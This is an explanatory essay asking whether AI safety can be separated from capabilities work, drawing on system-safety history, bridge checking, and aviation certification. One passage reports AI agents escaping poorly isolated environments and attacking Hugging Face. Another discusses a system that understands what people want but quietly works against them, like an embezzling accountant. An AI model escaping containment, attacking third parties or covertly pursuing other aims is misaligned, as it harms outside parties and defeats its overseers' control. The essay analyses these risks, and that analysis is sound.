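# Can safety engineering be separated from capabilities engineering? AI compared with other safety-critical fields

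## What safety engineering is, and four ways it might be separate

Safety engineering is the part of engineering that aims to prevent harm from the things engineers build. In aviation, nuclear power and weapons programmes, it has had its own specialists and standards since the mid-twentieth century. Its place in artificial intelligence (AI) is disputed. Some AI researchers argue that "AI safety" should not be a discipline of its own, because making a system safe is part of making it work, just as keeping a bridge standing is part of building it. Others work in safety teams and publish in a field of that name. The dispute arises partly because "separate" can mean at least four different things.

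### Safety, reliability and capability

Capability is what a system can do, measured by the tasks it completes. Reliability is the probability that a component or system performs its specified function for a given time. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and it depends on both the system and the conditions in which it is used. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the American military standard, defines safety more strictly as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. No working aircraft fully meets that definition, and the standard sets "acceptable risk" as the practical goal.

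Reliability and safety are different, though easy to confuse. Suppose a chemical plant has a cooling-water valve that has always worked as specified. If the specification requires the valve to hold its position whenever an alarm sounds, and an alarm sounds just as the reaction is heating up, the reactor will overheat even though every part is working as specified.

Something very similar happened at a batch reactor in England, as Leveson (2003) describes in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*. The plant's programmers had been told to make the computer leave all controlled variables as they were and sound an alarm if a fault occurred. The computer then received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. By coincidence, catalyst had just been added to the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water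 flow low, so the reactor overheated, and the relief valve lifted and discharged the contents into the atmosphere.

A plant can also be safe when one of its parts is unreliable. A cooling valve that sticks every month, but always fully open, may reduce the plant's production without hurting anyone.

Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that even a system that is reliable as a whole can be unsafe. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood. Increasing reliability can even reduce safety. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage. Leveson describes producing chemicals as the plant's mission, and not poisoning bystanders as a constraint on how the plant may carry out that mission. In a few systems, such as air traffic control, safety is part of the mission, but it still competes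 with other goals, because controllers can handle more aircraft if they let them fly closer together.

### How system safety arose

System safety is the discipline that grew up around this distinction. It identifies hazards early and controls them through design and organisation over a system's whole life. It came out of American military aviation and missile work. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died in them, according to figures Leveson cites. The losses were usually blamed on pilot error, but many flight engineers in the industry argued that designers had to build safety into an aircraft just as they built in performance, stability and structural integrity. The engineers who made this argument in the 1950s went on to found a separate safety discipline, whereas some AI researchers now use nearly the same argument against having one.

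Ballistic missiles made the problem harder to ignore, because they had no pilots to blame for accidents. On the first of them, Atlas and Titan, nobody had safety as a specific job. As was normal at the time, each designer, manager and engineer was responsible for it as part of their own work, and many problems at the interfaces between parts went unnoticed until too late. Within 18 months of the 71 Atlas F missiles entering service, four blew up in their silos during operational testing. In one of these accidents, the designers had planned the silo elevator's counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile to the surface, and had not considered that crews would also have to lower it if it wasn't launched. On the way down, the drive mechanism could not hold the missile for the last five feet.

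Fixing the deficiencies that investigators found would have cost so much that the military retired the whole system and accelerated its successor, Minuteman. In 1962 the Air Force published the first military specification on system safety, and Minuteman became the first weapon with a formal safety programme written into its contracts. The Department of Defense extended the requirement to all development contracts in 1966 and issued a general standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969. NASA, whose safety work had concentrated on industrial workers, followed after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. This history shows fairly clearly what went wrong when everyone shared responsibility for safety, but it is hard to tell how much the new arrangement achieved, because Minuteman differed from Atlas in more than its safety programme.

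Civil aviation engineers instead set a reliability target for each component and changed the design after each accident, a method called "fly-fix-fly". Leveson thinks this works well for airliners because their designs change slowly and past accidents remain a good guide. It was useless for nuclear missiles, because the first accident might be catastrophic and each missile used new technology. Advanced AI looks more like the missiles in both respects.

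### What safety engineers do

Under the 2012 military standard, engineers list the conditions that could lead to harm, called hazards, over the system's life, including disposal. They rate each hazard for severity, from negligible to catastrophic (such as a death or a loss of $10 million or more), and for probability, from frequent to improbable. The two ratings together give a risk level. A catastrophic hazard still counts as a medium risk when its probability is below about one in a million.

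Then they work down a list of remedies in order of decreasing effectiveness. In the case of the English reactor it might have run like this:

1. Eliminate the hazard, for instance by choosing a reaction that cannot run away.
2. Alter the design to make the accident less likely or less severe, for instance by having the water valve open before the catalyst valve.
3. Add a protective device, such as a relief valve that empties into a closed tank.
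4. Add a warning, such as a temperature alarm.
5. Write procedures and train the operators.

A sixth probability rating, "eliminated", applies only when the hazard no longer exists. The Department of Defense says that no amount of training or warning can justify this rating.

Every field that uses these methods shares a few terms. A fail-safe design leaves the system in a harmless state when something fails. A nuclear plant can usually reach such a state by shutting down. An airliner in flight often cannot, so its designers aim for fail-operational behaviour, in which the system keeps performing its essential function after a failure, commonly because a spare part takes over. Graceful degradation means that a system loses function in planned steps as parts fail, instead of all at once. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated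 use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that developers in many industries start writing a safety case early and eventually submit it to a regulator.

### How a modern AI model is made

Developers of general-purpose AI train a system's behaviour rather than writing it out by hand. They start with a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths are set by numbers called weights. In pretraining, they run a very large body of text or other data through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors, which for a language model are errors in predicting the next piece of text. In post-training, they show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The score may come from people's judgements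 or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Finally, they put safeguards around the finished model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of its use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, and less from size alone. Post-training is also where developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so much of the work on both capability and safety now happens at the same stage.

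### Four senses of "separate"

Someone who calls safety separate may mean that it is a distinct *property*, which a system can have or lack regardless of what else it does well. The reactor is good evidence for this. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies the point to AI and criticizes the field for confusing the reliability of a model with the safety of a system. A face-recognition system that never errs can still be used to persecute a minority. Weather-forecasting models err often, but pilots can manage the errors because they get updated measurements and are trained for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that no AI model can be safe in isolation. McDermid and colleagues also stress context, noting that the same humanoid robot needs a gentle grip in a care home and a dependable off-switch for maintenance crews in a factory. This seems right, but some features of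 a model, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a weapon, raise the risk in so many settings that it makes sense to test for them before anyone knows where the model will be used.

In a second sense, safety is a separate *component* that engineers add to a system that already works, such as a relief valve or a chatbot's content filter. The field of system safety grew largely out of distrust of this idea. Leveson cites an estimate that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety are made in the earliest phases of a project, and she argues that protective equipment added later usually costs more and is less effective. Dobbe makes the same objection to filters and to training on human feedback, which he thinks may make a model more reliable but cannot by themselves support a claim that it is safe.

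Still, the nuclear industry relies heavily on added barriers because combining them can make failure much less likely. If each of three barriers fails one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a single event can defeat all three, the chance of losing them together may be no better than one in a hundred. Engineers call such a shared failure a common-cause failure. Leveson notes that the independence assumption depends on the barriers working by different physical principles, and that replacing physical devices with software undermines it. AI developers also stack safeguards, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "defence-in-depth". McDermid and colleagues suggest borrowing the analysis of common-cause failures to judge how strong the combined safeguards are.

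Safety and capability might also be separate in the *effects of research*, if a piece of work can advance safety without also advancing capability. People in AI who care about this use the term "differential progress" for progress on safety relative to capability, rather than on both together. In an example that McDermid and colleagues discuss, the two seem to have advanced together. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its model o1 to reason step by step before answering. The model did better than its predecessors at mathematics and programming, and was also much better at withstanding jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. These are the developer's own measurements of one model, so they show that a single technique can improve both, but not how often this happens.

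The last sense concerns *organisation*, or whether people other than the builders should be responsible for safety. Independence matters here, meaning that checkers are free from the budget, schedule and authority of the people they check. Established practice is mixed. The Department of Defense treats system safety as a key element of systems engineering and says that safety staff do not take over hazard management from the other engineering disciplines. McDermid and colleagues describe a similar division of labour across industries. Developers do much of the analysis, because it requires access to the design's details, and outsiders scrutinise it. That scrutiny is more independent when the potential harm is greater.

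Safety engineering can be separate in one of these senses without being separate in the others. At the English reactor, safety was a distinct property, since every part worked and the plant was still dangerous. The plant also had a safety component, the relief valve, which worked as intended by releasing the reactor's contents. In Leveson's view, the better remedy is to open the water valve before the catalyst valve, which changes the sequence without adding a part. Working that out presumably contributes to both safety and production, since the company can sell a batch that stays in the reactor. None of this determines who should have spotted the problem. A safety engineer could have found it by reviewing the interface between software and chemistry, and so could a process engineer by asking the programmers what "leave everything as it was" would mean in the middle of a reaction.

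### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

Safety engineers already count AI as part of their subject. A newer wording of the military standard, reproduced in AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, requires programmes to assess hazards from artificial intelligence and autonomy along with other hazards. Some writers go further and treat AI safety as simply a branch of safety engineering. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) calls this view the Engineering Conception and argues against it.

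They begin by asking what would make the view substantive. Nobody denies that both fields try to prevent harm, so its proponents must mean that safety engineering has distinctive methods, and that work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies those methods to AI. They grant that much technical work fits this description. Studies of how models perform under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and use, look like ordinary efforts to estimate and improve reliability. Studies of systems that learn the wrong goal from a badly chosen reward look like hazard identification.

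Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the definition excludes too much work that aims to reduce harm, such as theoretical work on whether intelligent agents in general would have reasons to seek power, philosophical work on what AI systems should be aligned with, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. If funders and governments took the Engineering Conception seriously, they would neglect such work whatever its merits, and companies could claim to be committed to safety while ignoring it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the Safety Conception, on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI.

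The objection is stronger against narrow definitions of safety engineering than against broad ones. In 1968 Jerome Lederer, who ran safety for NASA's crewed flights, wrote that system safety includes the attitudes of designers, the effects of the legal system and political considerations, among much else. A discipline that broad could include a licensing scheme. It less clearly includes an argument about what all sufficiently intelligent agents would want, because such an argument doesn't analyze any particular system. Harding and Kirk-Giannini seem to be right on this point.

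They classify research by its aim, but the o1 case is about effects. A project can aim purely at safety and still make models more capable, and they accept that one piece of work may belong to several fields. They also advise AI companies not to keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. That would merge two groups who both work on preventing harm, but it leaves open whether either group should report to the people building the product.

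## The argument from bridges and jet engines

People who doubt that AI safety should be a separate field often argue by analogy with older kinds of engineering, especially bridge building. Wiblin and Harris (2019) give the best-known version in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*. They write that keeping a bridge up is central to the whole project, not a job that bridge builders hand to a few "bridge not falling down engineers". The passage introduces a podcast interview with Kohli, who led a team at the AI laboratory DeepMind that worked on making AI systems safe and robust.

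Robert Wiblin offered the bridge comparison while interviewing Kohli, and said he couldn't remember who had given it to him. Kohli agreed with it, but his own arguments were about seatbelts and translation.

### Seatbelts and translation

Kohli thinks an organisation benefits directly from safety work, though he said many people see it as a sort of tax on what the organisation really wants to do. He gave the example of driving around the planet. A driver without a seatbelt will almost certainly complete the first kilometre, but a driver who completes the whole trip will probably be one who wore a belt.

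He gave no figures, but some invented ones show how the argument works. Suppose a driver without a belt has a 1 in 100,000 chance per kilometre of a crash that ends the trip. The driver is almost certain to complete one kilometre, but the chance of completing 40,000, roughly the distance around the equator, is only about 67 percent (0.99999^40,000). If a belt would let the driver carry on after half of those crashes, the risk of not finishing falls from about 33 percent to about 18 percent, which gives anyone who seriously wants to get around the world a strong reason to wear one.

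This is a good argument for a company whose system will run millions of times. It is weaker for a system that will be used only briefly, and Kohli seems to accept that. When Wiblin asked whether some capabilities work should wait until safety work had caught up, Kohli said it depended on the context. In his view, people who deploy AI where lives are at stake ought to understand how it behaves, but people running an experiment can reasonably just try things.

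Kohli's argument covers the harms that stop a project from succeeding, which may be only some of the harms it can do. A seatbelt protects the driver, who wants to finish the trip, but it doesn't protect pedestrians, and a driver could hit one and still get around the world. Similarly, a chemical plant can make its product reliably while poisoning the neighbourhood.

Kohli's argument about research treats machine learning as a translation service. Developers specify the behaviour they want, and training turns that specification into a system that is supposed to behave that way. The specification is often only a set of examples, such as correctly labelled photographs, and it is always incomplete, because nobody can list every possible photograph. Developers therefore have to find out whether the system has learned the behaviour they intended or merely memorised the examples. Kohli mentions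 image classifiers that score very well on a standard test but label a school bus as an ostrich after someone alters the picture slightly.

If the ostrich is a mistake in translation, then a better translator will make the system both more useful and safer. On this view, everyone in machine learning is already working on robustness, even if they don't call it that. Kohli said that every practitioner should be asking whether their system would work outside the examples. When Wiblin asked for research that would help safety without being labelled safety research, Kohli named optimisation, a very general branch of mathematics for finding the best values for many variables at once.

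The argument works well as long as the specification is right. If developers specify the wrong thing, a better translator will reproduce their mistake more faithfully. Kohli was aware of this, and expected deciding what to specify to be harder than checking whether a system met the specification.

Some of his team's own work fits the translation picture less neatly. The team wanted to prove that a trained network could not make certain mistakes. There are far too many possible altered images to test one at a time, so the team described a whole set of alterations at once by its upper and lower limits. Suppose a unit in a network doubles one input and subtracts another. If the first input is between 0.9 and 1.1, and the second is between 0.4 and 0.6, the output must be between 1.2 and 1.8. If only outputs below 1 cause trouble, no inputs in those ranges can cause it. Repeating the calculation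 through every layer gives limits on the network's final answer. Developers learn something about the network's safety from such a proof, but the proof doesn't give the network any new abilities.

DeepMind did not organise itself as the bridge comparison might suggest. Besides Kohli's team, it had a technical AGI safety team, which studied the problems that might come with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could in principle tackle any task. Kohli told Wiblin and Harris that the two teams shared techniques and that their underlying problems were much the same. He evidently did not see robustness being everyone's concern as a reason not to employ people who work only on it.

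### Russell's version

In their notes to the interview, Wiblin and Harris connect the bridge view with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook. They report that Russell has suggested that, if the view is right, it may be time to retire the term "AI safety research". Their references include a lecture by Russell on the long-term future of AI, and Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, describes a lecture he gave on that subject in Cambridge. In his slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell compares AI with nuclear fusion rather than with bridges. He writes that solving the problem of control should be an intrinsic part of AI, just as containment is part of fusion research.

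A fusion reactor typically uses magnets to hold an extremely hot gas away from its walls. If this containment fails, the gas cools and the reaction stops, so researchers would have to work on containment to get any power, even if they cared nothing about safety. Today's nuclear power plants use fission instead, and the heavy concrete containment building around most fission reactors adds nothing to their output. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had produced electricity for more than two years without a full containment building.

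If AI is like fusion, developers will have to solve the safety problem to have a product at all, whereas if it is like fission, they could sell the product for years without solving it. Russell seems to have been unsure which it is. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he predicted that makers of household robots would have a huge economic incentive to get human values right, because customers would stop buying after one or two robots had cooked the family cat for dinner. But he said he didn't know whether systems that behaved well would keep doing so as they became more intelligent, or whether they would need better and better descriptions of what people value.

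Russell's slides end with a warning that AI researchers may need to make "a fundamental change in the way the field defines itself". He was urging them to take on work he thought they were neglecting, whereas the bridge comparison, as people now use it, tends to reassure them that they are already doing it.

### LeCun's turbojet

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is much more reassuring. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his time as chief AI scientist at Meta, he discussed the fear that someone will switch on a slightly flawed superintelligent system and immediately lose control of it. He compared that scenario to planning the first transatlantic jet in 1960, putting a thousand people in it without any tests, and hoping it wouldn't blow up, which he said would of course be stupid. Airliners became very safe through decades of careful engineering,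 most of which an outsider could not follow. Designing a reliable turbojet takes expertise that nobody needs to imagine hundreds of ways for one to fail.

LeCun had been making such comparisons for years. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a Facebook post in which LeCun wrote that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. Muehlhauser replied that LeCun was arguing against a fear of malevolent machines, which nobody he knew of held, and that the actual worry was about machines with ordinary goals and harmful side effects. He cited Russell's explanation that a system which optimises for only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extremes. For instance, a routing program told only to minimise delivery times might send every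 lorry down the same residential street. Such an omission from a goal is much harder to spot than missing brakes, which an engineer can see from a car's drawings.

LeCun also uses the comparison to make a point about timing. The forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him as saying that worrying today about the alignment of superhuman AI is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. The first turbojet aircraft flew in 1939. The argument is that engineers can't make a machine safe before they have a design for it, and LeCun told TIME that nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system.

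LeCun thinks a safe AI system would have hard-wired objectives and be unable to produce any output that violated them. Its designers would choose these objectives much as legislators write laws. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, he again compares AI with aircraft, but also credits regulation as well as careful engineering. That addition is significant because regulators don't build the aircraft. LeCun doesn't believe today's chatbots have the design he favours. According to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, he considers large language models, the systems behind those chatbots, intrinsically unsafe. So even if he is right about turbojets, his argument gives little reason to think that the AI companies are selling now is safe.

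LeCun's latest remarks apply similar reasoning to a real accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In October, as El Destape's *Está delirando* reports, LeCun blamed OpenAI for running the agents in environments that it had not properly isolated. He said the agents had done what they were designed to do, and that better security could have prevented the attack. He may well be right, but this makes his earlier argument harder to accept, because that argument relied on engineers not doing anything so obviously unwise. OpenAI had as much experience with such systems as almost anyone, and it still ran its agents in environments they could escape.

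TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's account of how airliners became safe, saying that the trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. Some of those deaths came after careful testing. De Havilland, which built the first jet airliner, the Comet, had repeatedly pressurised a section of the cabin to see how long the metal would last. But the company had already tested that section at much higher pressure, which left the metal more resistant to cracking than it was in an ordinary Comet. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months, killing 56 people. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and pressurised it repeatedly until it split.

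The French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* treats this history, in which engineers build a plane, it crashes, and they improve it, as support for LeCun's view. This fly-fix-fly approach is tolerable only if society can survive each crash and learn from it, which was not true of nuclear missiles. LeCun would probably answer that AI developers will also start with small, weak systems. That is true, but it helps only if weak systems fail in similar ways to strong ones.

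Learning from accidents is also slow. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, by a Harvard academic, accepts much of what Kohli and LeCun say. It treats safety as a capability and expects people to spend more on it as they give AI more important work. But deaths per passenger-kilometre in commercial flying took 50 years to fall by a factor of about a hundred, even though almost everyone involved has a strong interest in preventing crashes. A steady improvement of that size would be about 9 percent a year, which leaves 63 percent of the original risk after five years. The same writer thinks AI may go from the equivalent of bicycles to the equivalent of spaceships in a decade. Airlines can also count the flights that land safely, but no single number like that exists for a system that can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

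### Christiano's reply

Later in 2019, Wiblin put Kohli's views to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019) reproduces their exchange. Christiano had only skimmed the transcript of Kohli's interview, but he agreed with much of it. He thought getting AI systems to do what people want was closely linked to making them more capable. He also thought people would more likely than not find a good solution, and had a reasonable chance of doing so even without special effort from those who worry about the long-term future.

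He disagreed about whether it matters which research people do. Some work mainly changes when things become possible, while other work changes how they turn out. Suppose that a dangerous capability will arrive in 2040, and that a method for making it safe will arrive in 2042. For two years, people will have the capability without the method. If average AI research brings everything forward by a year, the dates become 2039 and 2041, and the dangerous period still lasts two years. If researchers instead work only on the method and bring it forward by three years, it will be ready in 2039, a year before the capability arrives.

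Christiano calls this second kind of effect differential progress, and says that AI work on average contributes nothing to it, almost by definition. A person who improves a randomly chosen AI product helps to solve the safety problem but also makes it arrive sooner, and the two effects roughly cancel. The distinction is still meaningful, even though it is difficult in practice to tell which date a particular piece of research has moved.

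The example assumes that researchers can move the second date on its own. LeCun's remark about 1920 implies that they can't. If they could develop the method only by studying a system that already had the capability, and needed two years to do it, the method would always come two years after the capability, and starting early would be pointless. That must be true of some methods but not all, since Kohli's team could use small networks to work out how to put limits on a network's answers, long before anyone had to rely on large ones. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* predicts that future systems will be largely scaled-up versions of current models. If so, researchers can develop and test safety techniques now, though the paper doubts that techniques which show no sign of working on current models will work on later ones.

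It is less clear that average research is neutral. When Wiblin asked what would happen if all AI progress, in both safety and capabilities, went 20 percent faster, Christiano said it wouldn't matter much for alignment. He thought it would probably be good for people and animals over the next hundred years, but he found other effects, such as how much computing hardware would be available, very hard to judge. Bensinger commented that he would consider such a speed-up bad news. One reason to side with Bensinger is that some safeguards don't depend on AI research. Suppose a government will have trained inspectors in 2041 regardless of how fast research goes. A capability that arrives in 2040 would go uninspected for one year, but if average research brought it forward to 2039, it would go uninspected for two.

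Christiano also distinguishes failures that make a product useless from failures that could send civilisation in a bad direction. An assistant that keeps misunderstanding its instructions is an example of the first kind. He regards this largely as a problem of capability, because the assistant needs a better model of what its user wants, and companies have to solve it to make money. He worries more about a system that understands very well what people want but isn't trying to help them get it. An accountant who can't add will soon be fired, but one who embezzles carefully may keep the job for years. Becoming better at accounting would only make the theft harder to find.

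This is a serious problem for the seatbelt argument. The need to build something useful pushes developers to fix the failures that they and their customers notice, but gives them much less reason to look for failures that have not yet caused any harm. Christiano didn't claim that the two sorts of failure never overlap. He was enthusiastic about Kohli's own research, because ordinary training corrects only mistakes in situations that have already come up and does nothing to rule out a catastrophic mistake in a new one. In adversarial testing, people invent situations in which the system might fail. No one can think of every such situation, and mathematical proofs are partly a response to that limitation.

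Kohli and Christiano largely agree about which research is valuable, but they differ over what to tell someone who wants to help. Kohli thinks nearly any work in machine learning will involve the problem of robustness. Christiano thinks people can have a big impact by choosing their problems carefully, although he adds that anyone who cares about making a product robust will make many small decisions that help. He would also gladly accept a world with twice as many people working on AI if half of them really cared about its long-term effects. He estimated "tens of percent" odds of losing most of the value of the future, and took Kohli to be more optimistic.

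### Who checks a bridge?

Bridges can have hidden failures too, since one that is too weak for a rare load may carry ordinary traffic for years without any sign of trouble. Designers guard against this much as Wiblin and Harris suggest, by including safety in their calculations from the beginning. Under the European standard for road bridges, they typically multiply both the weight of the bridge and the weight of its traffic by 1.35 before working out how strong each part must be. A girder that they expect to carry 100 tonnes of bridge and 40 tonnes of traffic must therefore be able to carry 189 tonnes. The extra strength comes from the original design rather than from a specialist's later addition, and it isn't a separate part of the finished girder.

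Even so, many countries also require an independent engineer to check the design. The Quebec Bridge shows why they might want one. Theodore Cooper, among the most respected bridge engineers in North America, oversaw its design from New York. On his recommendation the main span was lengthened from 1,600 feet to 1,800, but the company building the bridge didn't properly update its weight estimate. In 1903 Canada's railway department proposed having another engineer review Cooper's work. He objected that this would make him a subordinate, and the department relented. When he learned in 1906 that the bridge was heavier than planned, much of the steel had already been made. He estimated that the stresses would be 7 to 10 percent higher than calculated, and accepted them.

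On 29 August 1907, while the bridge was still under construction, parts of its lower frame buckled and the southern half collapsed into the St Lawrence River, killing 75 workers. The royal commission that investigated blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and by the company's designer, Peter Szlapka. It also concluded that engineers did not yet know enough about how very large steel columns behave under load. A reviewer in 1903 might therefore have missed the weakness in the columns, but recalculating the weight for the longer bridge required no new science. Cooper knew that keeping the bridge up was part of his job, but someone who was not already committed to the original figures would have had a good chance of catching the error in the weight.

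Britain tightened its rules after accidents to box-girder bridges, in which hollow boxes of thin steel plate support the road. In June 1970, one collapsed during construction at Milford Haven in Wales and killed four people. In October, part of the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne, which the same British firm had designed, fell and killed 35. A committee under the physicist Alec Merrison recommended independent checks of both the design and the contractor's construction method, and a clear division of responsibility between engineer and contractor. Independent checking then became part of the official approval procedure for highway bridges.

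The British procedure now requires checkers to be more independent of the designers for more difficult structures. Another engineer from the design team may check a simple structure. A more complicated bridge needs a separate checking team, which can belong to the same company. For the most complex or unusual designs, the checkers must come from a different company. McDermid and colleagues found much the same pattern in other industries.

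In Germany, the states license experienced structural engineers as checking engineers. The public authority responsible for a project normally appoints one to review the calculations and drawings, so the designer can't pick a lenient colleague. In several states the full title is *Prüfingenieur für Standsicherheit*, and *Standsicherheit* means roughly "security against falling down". German engineers can therefore qualify as something very similar to the "bridge not falling down engineers" that Wiblin and Harris meant as an absurdity.

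Bridge building supports the original comparison's claim that safety is part of every designer's work, not a component added at the end, since the German checker doesn't take over the designer's responsibility. It doesn't support the claim that no separate people are needed, because bridge engineers in these countries work with separate checkers. Checking is also a fairly pure case of differential work in Christiano's sense, since it makes a bridge less likely to fall without making the bridge longer or speeding up its construction.

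An engineer who checks a design can miss the same flaw as its designer. Germany already required such checks when a box-girder bridge over the Rhine at Koblenz collapsed during construction in 1971, killing 13 people. Designers and checkers had learned the same inadequate methods for predicting when thin steel plates would buckle. This was probably what safety engineers call a common-cause failure.

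AI developers would have a more basic difficulty in copying the arrangement. A checking engineer can use a well-tested theory of structures to calculate from a bridge's drawings whether it will stand. Nobody has a comparable theory that would let an outsider calculate what a large neural network will do from its weights. Kohli's method comes closest, but it can only prove properties that someone has stated exactly, such as that small changes to a picture of a school bus won't make the network label it an ostrich.

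## Fly-by-wire airliners and their degraded modes

Airliners come up in arguments about AI safety almost as often as bridges do. They are a harder test of the comparison because an airliner's controls have to keep working after some of their parts fail, whereas a bridge only has to stand. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Much of the equipment that makes the aircraft fly also keeps it from crashing.

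According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), someone who flew every day at 2022 risk levels would go about 25,000 years before having a fatal accident. The National Academies also say that engineers often try to divide a system's allowable risk among its parts. Aviation has unusually detailed rules for doing this.

### How engineers set the targets

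The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, explains its method in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The method starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the aircraft's functions early in the design and consider what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. For pitch control, which raises and lowers the nose, they would consider both losing it completely and an elevator (the movable surface on the tail) swinging to its limit without a command. They also assess functions that no regulation requires, such as an autopilot, because a faulty one can destroy the aircraft.

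They then put each failure condition into one of five classes. The class determines how often the condition is allowed to occur and how rigorously the builder must develop any software that could cause it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same classes and probabilities.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
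| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |

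A catastrophic condition must also not result from any single failure. Engineers must assume that any one part will fail on any flight, however reliable it is. The FAA exempts only failures that any knowledgeable person would agree won't happen, and it doesn't let builders use probabilities to argue for an exemption.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the safety target for Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in 10 million hours from all its systems. Adding up every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each to occur at most once in a billion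 hours. Later European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, describes the number 100 as arbitrary.

The target is looser than it sounds. Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year over 30 years, or 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9 percent chance of occurring in that time, but 100 such conditions would together cause about nine accidents. The FAA says that the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them isn't enough if experience shows that a failure can happen. It has kept them because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

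### Dividing the risk among the parts

Engineers usually work out what each part must achieve with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the disaster and works down to the failures that could cause it. Suppose an aircraft loses pitch control if both of its control computers fail or if all of its hydraulic systems fail. The engineers might allow each of these two causes half of the one-in-a-billion probability. On a one-hour flight, a single computer would meet that target only if it failed less than once in two billion hours. Two independent computers would meet it if each failed about once in 45,000 hours, since (1/45,000)² is roughly 0.5 in a billion. Engineers can build a computer that reliable and have some hope of showing that it is.

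This assumes that both computers were working at take-off. A backup may have failed weeks earlier without anyone noticing, which engineers call a latent failure. If a backup fails once in 100,000 hours and mechanics check it every 100 hours, the chance that it has already failed rises to about 1 in 1,000 just before each check. The main system must then fail no more than once in a million hours for the pair to meet the target.

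Until recently, American rules allowed builders to certify an aircraft in which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe, as the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) acknowledges. Under a new rule that took effect in September 2024, builders must show that they can't practically design out such a combination before they may rely on its being unlikely. EASA had adopted similar criteria in 2020, and the two agencies' rules now differ in only a few places. EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2026) proposes further changes, including to the safety assessment standards, but describes them all as non-controversial.

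### Who checks the software?

Software doesn't fit this arithmetic, because it doesn't wear out. A program with a mistake will fail every time it meets the conditions that expose the mistake, and nobody knows in advance how often that will be. Testing can't establish the failure rate either, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible and lets builders use "development assurance" instead, a set of checks on the requirements, design and finished code that becomes more demanding as the possible harm increases.

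For software, both agencies accept DO-178C, a standard released in December 2011 (Holloway, 2015, *Explicate '78*). Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance*, a builder who uses it should satisfy every objective for the software's assigned level. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, counts 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. At Level A, testers have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program raises the spoilers (panels that reduce the wing's lift) only when the wheels are spinning and the throttles are idle, testers need one case in which the wheels alone change the outcome and another in which the throttles do.

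All this shows that the program does what its requirements say, which may not be enough to make it safe. McCormick, Graydon and colleagues point out in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty* that DO-178C leaves safety itself to a wider process. If programmers choose behaviour that the requirements don't cover, they must tell the system safety team, who can then write new requirements. The program at the English chemical reactor might have passed every such test, because it did exactly what its programmers had been told to make it do.

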